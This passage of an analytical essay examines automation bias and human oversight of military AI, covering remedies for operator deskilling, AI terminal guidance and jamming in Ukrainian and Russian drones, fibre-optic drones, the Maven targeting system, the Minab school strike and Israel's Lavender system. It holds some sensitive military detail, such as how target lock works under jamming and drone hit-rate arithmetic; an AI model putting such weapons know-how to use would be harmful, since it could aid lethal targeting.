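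Hiring more people would avoid the choice between speed and care. Six reviewers spending 60 seconds per item could check all 360, letting through 18 errors, but the organisation would pay six salaries instead of one. The same arithmetic applies to an officer approving targets or a developer approving code, although the share of errors caught at each speed will differ.

### Remedies and what they cost

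Bainbridge suggested that operators could counter the loss of skill by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or by training on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work.

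An hour of practice in an eight-hour shift takes 12.5% of the operator's time away from production. Another form of training lets people experience a failure of the automation before they rely on it. Earlier research found that this affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 pooled experiments used it.

A second remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before receiving advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments couldn't measure how much answering first helped.

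This remedy can use up the time the machine was supposed to save. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In the invented example, if forming a judgement first raised the review time from 60 to 90 seconds per item, the reviewer would check 40 items an hour instead of 60.

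Showing people how confident the AI is would take much less time, but there is little evidence that it works. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the experiments that used them may have differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

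An organisation might improve results without slowing anyone down by giving the person and the machine the parts of a task each does best, instead of having the person review everything the machine does. In the 2026 analysis, this division was associated with better performance than people alone achieved, and better than the person or the machine alone, whichever did better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried it, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Competitors would have good reason to divide tasks this way. But people would lose practice at the machine's part, so by Bainbridge's argument they would be less able to take it over.

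None of these experiments tested whether organisations keep a remedy when a rival is gaining on them. Organisations seem most likely to cut practice and independent judgement, because these slow work down every day and help mainly when something goes wrong.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

Militaries may be better than companies at putting these remedies into practice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that militaries have unusual control over how people use a system, through testing, procedures and rigorous training. They also have decades of experience with automation. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they are to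 stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

Kahn uses this example to argue that putting a person in the loop can give a false sense of security and sometimes makes an accident more likely. But a launch lasts only seconds, so a pilot can concentrate throughout, while a soldier who watches a screen for hours has the attention problem Bainbridge described.

Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has also improved safety in nuclear power plants and airliners. They add that systems built on fixed rules work best in predictable settings and often perform poorly in new ones. A battlefield is much less predictable than a power plant, partly because the enemy tries to create situations the designers did not expect.

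There is little direct evidence on experienced crews. Most of the 18 pooled experiments used students. The trade-off between routine work and breakdowns did not look different in the three that used experts in realistic simulations, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers learn more by studying complex systems directly.

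Results are mixed even for a task as familiar as driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload when a car did part of the driving, while others found levels similar to those in manual driving.

The aircraft experiments could either overstate or understate automation bias in a real crew. A trained crew should be much better at identifying aircraft than participants who did barely better than guessing, and would have more information than a picture. But the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to use a system that failed so often. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy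 varied. The cadets also typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too little time for boredom or loss of skill to matter. Their 8.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often officers would approve a wrong target.

The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas military crews work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, they will make mistakes even if they are not biased themselves. In a culture of unquestioning trust like that of the Patriot crews in 2003, training operators to be sceptical would not be enough if their commanders expected them to follow the system.

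## Drones in Ukraine and autonomy as an answer to jamming

By June 2026, drones were flying about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the Russia-Ukraine war, according to CSIS. Most of the drones Ukraine builds are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. Each army jams the other's radio links. The war can therefore show whether jamming gives an advantage to drones that need no link, and whether armies respond by giving the pilot's tasks to software.

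The analyst Kateryna Bondar based *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She explains how the software works and why crews want it.

### From a jammed radio to a locked target

Jamming drowns out the video that an FPV drone sends to its pilot and the steering commands it receives. Russian units have large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. According to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), a drone that loses contact with its pilot either falls to the ground or keeps flying straight ahead.

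Terminal guidance, also known as target lock, lets the drone finish the attack without the link:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. When the pilot finds one, such as a truck, the pilot marks it by flipping a switch.
3. One program follows the truck from frame to frame, while another controls the drone's flight toward it.
4. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it fails, the drone completes the attack alone.

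In combat, the software can recognise and lock on to a target from about 1 km away on average, well outside the range of a portable jammer. For example, a drone flying at 25 metres per second would cover that kilometre in 40 seconds and spend the last 12 inside a jammed zone 300 metres deep. A large jammer could still cut the link before the pilot has found a target to mark.

A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon under the general definition, because a person has chosen the target. But if the link fails after the pilot marks a truck, no one can call off the attack, even if the pilot then realises that the truck is an ambulance. The pilot would also lose control of a drone without terminal guidance, but that drone would probably miss. The software may therefore make the pilot's mistake more harmful.

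Camera navigation helps a drone find its way when jamming blocks satellite positioning. The drone's computer works out its location by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones need such help to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 km wide along the border. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, automated part of the journey but still relied mainly on a person to steer its final approach. FPV drones with target lock instead automate the final approach and leave the earlier flight to a person.

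Jamming is only one of the problems terminal guidance solves. CSIS reports that a pilot's video can arrive two or three seconds late, that hills and buildings block radio signals, and that hitting a vehicle as it drives across the drone's path takes unusual skill. These problems would exist even if Russia had no jammers. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones. Competition with Russia therefore explains only part of the demand for terminal guidance.

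### How many drones it takes to hit a target

Max Makarchuk was the AI lead at Brave1, an organisation the Ukrainian government set up to support defence technology. In July 2024, he told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. The operators Bondar interviewed gave lower rates for ordinary missions. Makarchuk predicted that AI-guided drones could reach about 80%.

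If every flight has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate:

| Source | Who or what is flying | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | New pilots | As low as 10% | 10 |
| Reuters | Most FPV units | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Reuters | AI-guided drones (forecast) | About 80% | 1.25 |
| CSIS | Most missions with small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 6.7 to 10 |
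| CSIS | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| CSIS | Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25 to 1.4 |

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. Raising the hit rate from 40% to 80% halves the number of drones needed per hit, while raising it from 12.5% to 75% divides that number by six. CSIS also reports that crews with these systems often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which matches the lower starting rate.

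No one appears to have published an independent measurement of any of these rates. They come from people who fly, sell or promote the drones. Makarchuk's 80% was a forecast, but in October 2025 the introduction to an article by Kirichenko (2025) in War Room presented a rise from 30–50% to around 80% as something AI had already achieved. Readers who find the same numbers in several places could easily assume that each source confirms the others.

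Even an honest count of hits could overstate how much guidance helps, because commanders might give guided drones to their best crews or save them for clear days and easy targets. To rule this out, an army would have to distribute guided and unguided drones at random among the same crews. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The software usually gets the drone to the tank but can't reliably strike its weakest point, as a skilled pilot might.

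Newer figures don't settle the matter. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a late-2024 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, says early tests found AI-guided drones far more likely to hit. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives success rates as high as 95% for AI-assisted interceptor drones. But interceptors attack other drones in the air, so this figure can't confirm the forecast for attacks on vehicles.

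Terminal guidance could be worth buying even if the 80% figure is much too high. Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system would add about $150 to the price of a drone. If a drone costs $500 without guidance and hits 40% of the time, each hit costs $1,250. With guidance, the drone would cost $650, and each hit would be cheaper as long as the hit rate was above 52%. The claims about hit rates are too weak to show how well the software works, but an army could reasonably buy it after seeing a much smaller improvement than claimed.

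Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the government's goal for 2025 was to have AI guidance in roughly half of the drones it bought.

### Too few soldiers

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers would favour automation even without jamming. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukrainian front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some as few as 30%. Analysts put the army's total shortfall at 300,000. Yet a single FPV strike can take three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

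One solution would be to have each operator control many drones. The head of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for this purpose, told Reuters in 2024 that human pilots struggled to run operations with more than five drones, while AI could handle hundreds. He had a commercial interest in the claim, and the army had tried the software only experimentally. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian work on swarms was still limited to small experiments.

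Machines can also replace soldiers at the front without making any decisions. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. This kept infantry out of danger, but people still had to operate the machines remotely.

Terminal guidance helps with both jamming and the shortage, so the spread of target lock is poor evidence of which problem drove its adoption. At a 40% hit rate, a crew needs 2.5 flights per hit on average, and at 80% it needs only 1.25. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

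The Latvian company Origin Robotics supplies Ukraine with an interceptor drone called the Blaze. According to the news agency UNIAN, which summarised a Business Insider report in mid-2026, the Blaze locks on to its target and intercepts it by itself after a person confirms the attack. It destroys itself if it loses its link, so it does not attack out of contact. The company's chief executive said that autonomy mattered because small armies lack people.

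Jamming can stop a person from intervening during the last seconds of an attack, while a shortage of operators can leave them with less attention for each drone even when the link is perfect. If one operator's 20 drones all found targets in the same minute, the operator would have three seconds to judge each target.

### The fibre-optic alternative

Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine now use large numbers of fibre-optic drones. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the steering commands. This leaves no radio signal to jam, and the pilot stays in control until impact.

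Ukrainian troops first recorded the use of fibre-optic drones in combat in autumn 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. Russia soon gained the lead. The Atlantic Council says Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Later that year, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia was ahead in the number and range of these drones, Euromaidan Press reported in *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). Russia benefited from close ties with China, the leading producer of optical fibre.

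Ukraine then tried to catch up. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that the Ukrainian military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the Defence Procurement Agency in 2025, and about 344,000 more by April 2026. The 2025 deliveries equal about 8% of the 4.5 million FPV drones a year that the Australian Army Research Centre says Ukrainian companies were producing. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told RBC-Ukraine that the Russian share was about 15% to 20%. Both percentages are rough and don't cover exactly the same thing.

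The alternative to the cable is a radio-controlled drone with terminal guidance. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, is the best mass-produced example. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar's April 2026 paper for CSIS, reports that all mass-produced versions have basic terminal guidance.

| | Fibre-optic drone | Radio drone with terminal guidance |
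|---|---|---|
| Effect of jamming | None on the control link | Can cut the link before the pilot marks a target |
| Pilot's control | Until impact, unless the cable breaks | May end once the pilot has marked a target |
| Range | From 5 km to about 50 km, depending on the cable | 30–40 km for the first Molniya, up to 80 km for the second |
| Weight | A heavy spool, which requires a larger frame or a smaller warhead | A module that is often smaller than a bar of soap |
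| Extra cost | Cable and spool; fibre prices have risen and fluctuated by two to six times | About $50 to $150 |
| Uptake | 374,000 delivered to Ukraine in 2025 | Standard on the Molniya; about 2,200 launches of the second version in September 2025 |

Bondar argues that the Molniya's software resists jamming about as well as a fibre-optic cable, without reducing range, battery life and explosive power as a cable does. The software provides this resistance only after the pilot has marked a target. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* notes that fibre-optic drones are also slower and harder to fly than ordinary FPV drones.

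The cable also lets pilots search for targets in places where terminal guidance would not work. A Ukrainian commander told the Kyiv Independent that fibre-optic drones are very good for flying into a hangar, looking around and striking at once if there is something inside. They can also fly in forests. In these places the pilot may not find a target until the last moment, and so cannot lock on from a kilometre away.

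The history of these drones supports the first two links of the claim but not the third. Russia gained an advantage by resisting jamming, and Ukraine responded by buying the same kind of drone. Neither side had to hand a decision to the machine. Range also became part of the competition. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, announced that the range of Ukrainian fibre-optic drones had grown from 20 km to more than 40 km in three months, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reach strike range of over 40 kilometers*. Supply was harder to fix. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukraine was still struggling to make enough of these drones to a consistent standard.

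But a cable can't reach a refinery 1,000 km away, and each fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot. Fibre-optic drones therefore remove much of the pressure to automate that comes from jamming near the front, but not the pressure that comes from the shortage of soldiers. If Ukraine eventually lets drones choose their own targets at short range, the main reason may be to let one person run many drones, rather than to counter jamming.

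### What people still decide in Ukraine

In mid-2026, Ukrainian operators usually still found and chose the target. In a report summarised by UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all the systems on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. Some systems could fly a route on their own by matching camera images to stored maps.

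Official figures can understate the operator's role. In June 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry said that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor's attack. The software identifies, follows and intercepts the enemy drone. The operator still chooses the target and orders the attack, so the remaining 5% includes the most important decisions. A mistake is also less likely to kill someone when the target is a drone rather than a vehicle.

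In some attacks, a person chooses an area or a type of target and software finds the particular object. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who described an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone could search for and identify the target by itself if it lost contact. Ukraine reported something similar from Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when it launched drones from trucks near Russian airbases. It said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People chose the airbases knowing that bombers were there, but software may have chosen some of the aircraft.

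According to UNITED24 Media, the only evidence of a fully autonomous Ukrainian attack that killed soldiers comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. He told *New Scientist* that about two years earlier, ten drones with no connection to an operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His claim is plausible because the necessary technology exists, but without video or a second witness, it doesn't establish that the attack happened as he described. A single trial would also be weak evidence of normal practice.

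The defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. But according to the same article, Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how widely those rules apply. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that they would protect much, because he expects operators to defer to the AI. The experiments on automation bias partly support this worry, but nobody has published comparable data on Ukrainian drone crews.

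Manufacturers expect the human role to shrink. In the report UNIAN summarised, a director at the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics predicted that robots would carry out "practically autonomous" combat operations within 12 months. Like Makarchuk's 80%, this forecast comes from someone with a reason to be optimistic.

### Russia's drone without a radio

In most of the Russian drones in Bondar's April 2026 report, a person chooses the target. The Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background after an operator has marked it, but cannot identify what the object is. The Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, has received software that reportedly improves its final approach. Its maker said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

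Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's V2U drones from June and July 2025 found modems that could connect the drones to an operator through a mobile network. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they carried a computer that could run image-recognition software, which reportedly searches for vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and that it has continued to develop the drone despite civilian casualties.

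The missing modem is stronger evidence than most wartime claims because investigators can examine a captured drone instead of trusting its maker. If the drone had no way to communicate, no one could have approved its target or stopped it after launch. However, investigators cannot tell from the hardware alone how the drone chose what to hit on a particular flight, since someone could have programmed it to attack a fixed location.

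Evidence about the V2U's behaviour is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones chose their targets as a group. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven in May. The idea that V2Us recognise each other by markings painted on their wings is also an inference from images, as Bondar acknowledges.

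Whether the V2U counts as fully autonomous depends partly on the definition. In June 2026, Bondar and Matt Mande wrote for CSIS that no one had fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that could take a goal and work out everything else, including its route and how to strike. They said Russia had come closest with the V2U. The general definition of an autonomous weapon is less strict, and the V2U would meet it if the Ukrainian analysis is right.

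Russia's V2U drone is the clearest case in this war of a response to jamming that appears to have removed human oversight. Removing the modem meant that Ukraine had no control signal to jam, but it also prevented Russian operators from intervening. Ukraine faces heavy jamming too, and experts told UNN that its military AI is not fundamentally different from Russia's. Yet Ukraine's known systems mostly leave the choice of target to a person. Jamming gave both armies a reason to automate, but how far each went probably also depended on its rules, its need for operators, and how much harm to civilians it would accept.

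## Targeting software and the people who approve its targets

A Ukrainian drone pilot usually chooses a target by looking at it on video. In a larger campaign, headquarters staff choose most targets in advance, from more information than they could read. The US military increasingly does this work with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir.

### How Maven turns data into targets

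The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, the system now puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The two accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

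| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image | Analysts confirm or reject the label |
| Choosing | Keeps the list of possible targets | Staff decide which are lawful and which matter most |
| Matching | Ranks aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | An operator picks one |
| Approving | Sends the request up the chain of command | Commanders approve or reject it |
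| Assessing | Shows new images and stores damage reports | Analysts judge what the strike did |

People are involved at every step, but they check different things. The analyst who confirms a label looks at an image, while the commander who approves the strike may look mainly at what others have concluded from it. Some targets bypass the analyst's check because planners can load sites from an existing intelligence database, and it may have been years since anyone looked closely at those sites.

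Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a report in The New Yorker that a person needed only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks is a poor measure of oversight, since a lawyer and a commander could discuss a target for an hour between one click and the next. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, because people can validate the software's labels. That is true only if they have time to validate them, and CSIS gives no error rates from before and after the change. In earlier tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, so the analysts' check could matter a great deal.

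### Time per target

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of targets. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders now hope that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco does not say that a cell of 20 has done this, but combining the two figures shows what it would require:

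| People in the cell | Decisions per hour | Staff time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 hours |
| 20 | 100 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 72 seconds |

These are upper limits, because they assume that everyone in the cell does nothing but review targets. If one commander had to approve all 1,000, he or she would have 3.6 seconds for each decision.

Some decisions can take much longer than the average, though. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions were easy and took 10 seconds each, the 20 people would have more than 10 minutes for each of the other 100. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the corps could complete its review of a sensitive target within two hours, so some targets do get more time. But staff have to know which targets are difficult, and a school that a database lists as a military compound looks like an easy one.

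The best argument for such software is that it could give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target took 100 minutes of work, split in that way, and software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to 7. The people who set the pace would then decide whether staff spent 93 minutes analysing each target, or kept the analysis at 3 minutes and processed ten targets in the time that one used to take.

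The software may also prevent some mistakes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and each transfer was a chance to copy something wrongly. Probasco notes that Maven also maps friendly forces and stores damage assessments, so staff can compare a strike's expected and actual effects. But a lower error rate can still mean more mistakes overall if an army makes more strikes. An army that makes 100 strikes with a 2% error rate hits two wrong targets, while one that makes 1,000 strikes at 1% hits ten.

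### Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *The AI arms race* (2026), by the campaign group ForcesWatch, compares the 4,000 targets that American and Israeli forces reportedly attacked in four days with the roughly 3,000 that a US-led coalition struck in its first six months against the Islamic State group.

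Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software. The number of strikes also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are available, and a state has many more fixed military sites than an insurgent group. Planners had prepared target lists before the war began, so the 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent checking a target.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, gives a better indication of the time spent. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one of the strikes. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes.

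Officials presented the speed as a success. Admiral Brad Cooper directed the campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom). In a March statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Stanley (2026) wrote in testimony to Congress in May that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare worked, but how to extend it to more than three million users.

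### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intend to withhold it at least until after the elections. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the government can check it against the full findings.

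The accounts agree that the United States fired the missiles and that its information was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Centcom officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

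The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described several later chances to catch the error:

- The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one.
- Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, partly because commanders chose not to involve them in planning.
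- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they thought it would.

A UN fact-finding mission judged the conduct more harshly, finding that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. The mission saw reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

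None of this shows that AI picked out the school or mistook it for a base. The wrong label was already in the database when staff loaded the site into Maven, and the site later emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The officials criticised their colleagues' reliance on the software. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it, Common Dreams reported. No published finding confirms that Maven identified the school as a target, though many critics have assumed it did. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

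Another account complicates the charge of over-reliance. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, some people overrode a correct machine warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts could be true, since one officer may have dismissed an alert while another assumed the software would catch any problem. They may also refer to different programs.

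It is hard to know whether more time would have saved the school, because the wrong label went uncorrected for years when nobody faced a deadline. But a person with a recent satellite image and a few minutes to study it would have had a good chance of seeing the pitch. A separate review of civilian risk might have prompted someone to look, although Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether this would have been enough. The staff cuts would also have made such reviews difficult. If each took an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets would take a team of ten 100 hours and one person 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days.

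Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some inconsistencies. If so, such software could prevent errors like the one in Minab, provided that people act on its warnings.

Rivalry explains why the United States built Maven better than it explains the pace of the attack on 28 February. The 2017 memo that launched the project referred to keeping an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Hegseth told senators in 2026 that the country had "to stay ahead" in AI and named targeting as one of its uses, according to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. Planners of the opening attack wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a reason to hit many targets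 at once. But the United States chose the day, and it could have spent another week checking the target list unless it feared losing surprise. No source suggests that Iran's use of AI set the deadline.

No rival forced the Pentagon to cut its civilian-protection staff, either. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth favours "maximum lethality" and has criticised rules of engagement meant to limit civilian harm. A government with those views might have made the same cuts even without a competitor in AI.

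### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. In many situations, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system.

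Her argument fits the laboratory evidence on supervision, but she did not measure American targeting. The hearing page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Better evidence would be data on how long officers spend on each target, how often they reject one, and how many rejected targets were wrong.

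Congress may not have this information. Soon after the war began, NOTUS asked Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, whether a person always approved strikes. He said he did not have that level of detail and was not looking for it, according to *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

A bipartisan bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would guard against a mistaken yellow box, but it might not have prevented the mistake at Minab, which came from an ordinary database. An officer who checked the target against that database would have found a match. A useful check has to draw on newer or independent information, such as a recent photograph, whether or not AI helped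 produce it.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used software to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did so in Iran. ForcesWatch describes two systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and equipment to attack. Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to an armed group, based on data such as their contacts, travel, and phone and social media use.

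Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said after the 2021 war in Gaza that new AI tools had produced 100 targets a day there, where the military used to produce 50 a year. The military then had more targets than it could attack.

The best-known evidence about how people checked Lavender's output comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for a 2024 article in +972 Magazine. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". About 10% of the people the system marked were reportedly not members of an armed group. If reviewers caught none of these errors, about one in ten of the people they approved as targets would not have met the military's own criteria.

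The workload does not explain why each check took only 20 seconds. An officer who approved 60 targets a day at that speed would finish in 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow 8 minutes for each target. The officer may have had other duties, but it looks as if somebody decided that a longer check was unnecessary or would delay the bombing.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about wording, since a database that ranks people by how suspicious they look could fit either description. Whether analysts examined each target independently is more important. Officers can skip an examination that the army requires, and only records of individual approvals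 could show how often that happened.

Such records are not public. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools, but no outside investigator appears to have published an examination of Lavender itself. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its bombing rules within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Those rules would have permitted many more deaths however the military found its targets.

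This case is hard to explain as a race. Hamas had no comparable targeting software and no air force, so Israel would not have lost to a faster rival if its officers had spent 8 minutes on each target. Competition with stronger enemies such as Iran may have encouraged Israel to develop the tools, but the pace in Gaza seems to have come from a political and military decision to bomb heavily.

Armies can also adopt such software by copying friendly militaries rather than rivals. The British Army is developing a targeting project called Asgard, which ForcesWatch says will emulate American and Israeli military technology.

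### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have published far more about two older errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Both crews made the final decision to fire but trusted the system's wrong signals, and the investigations explain how they came to trust it.

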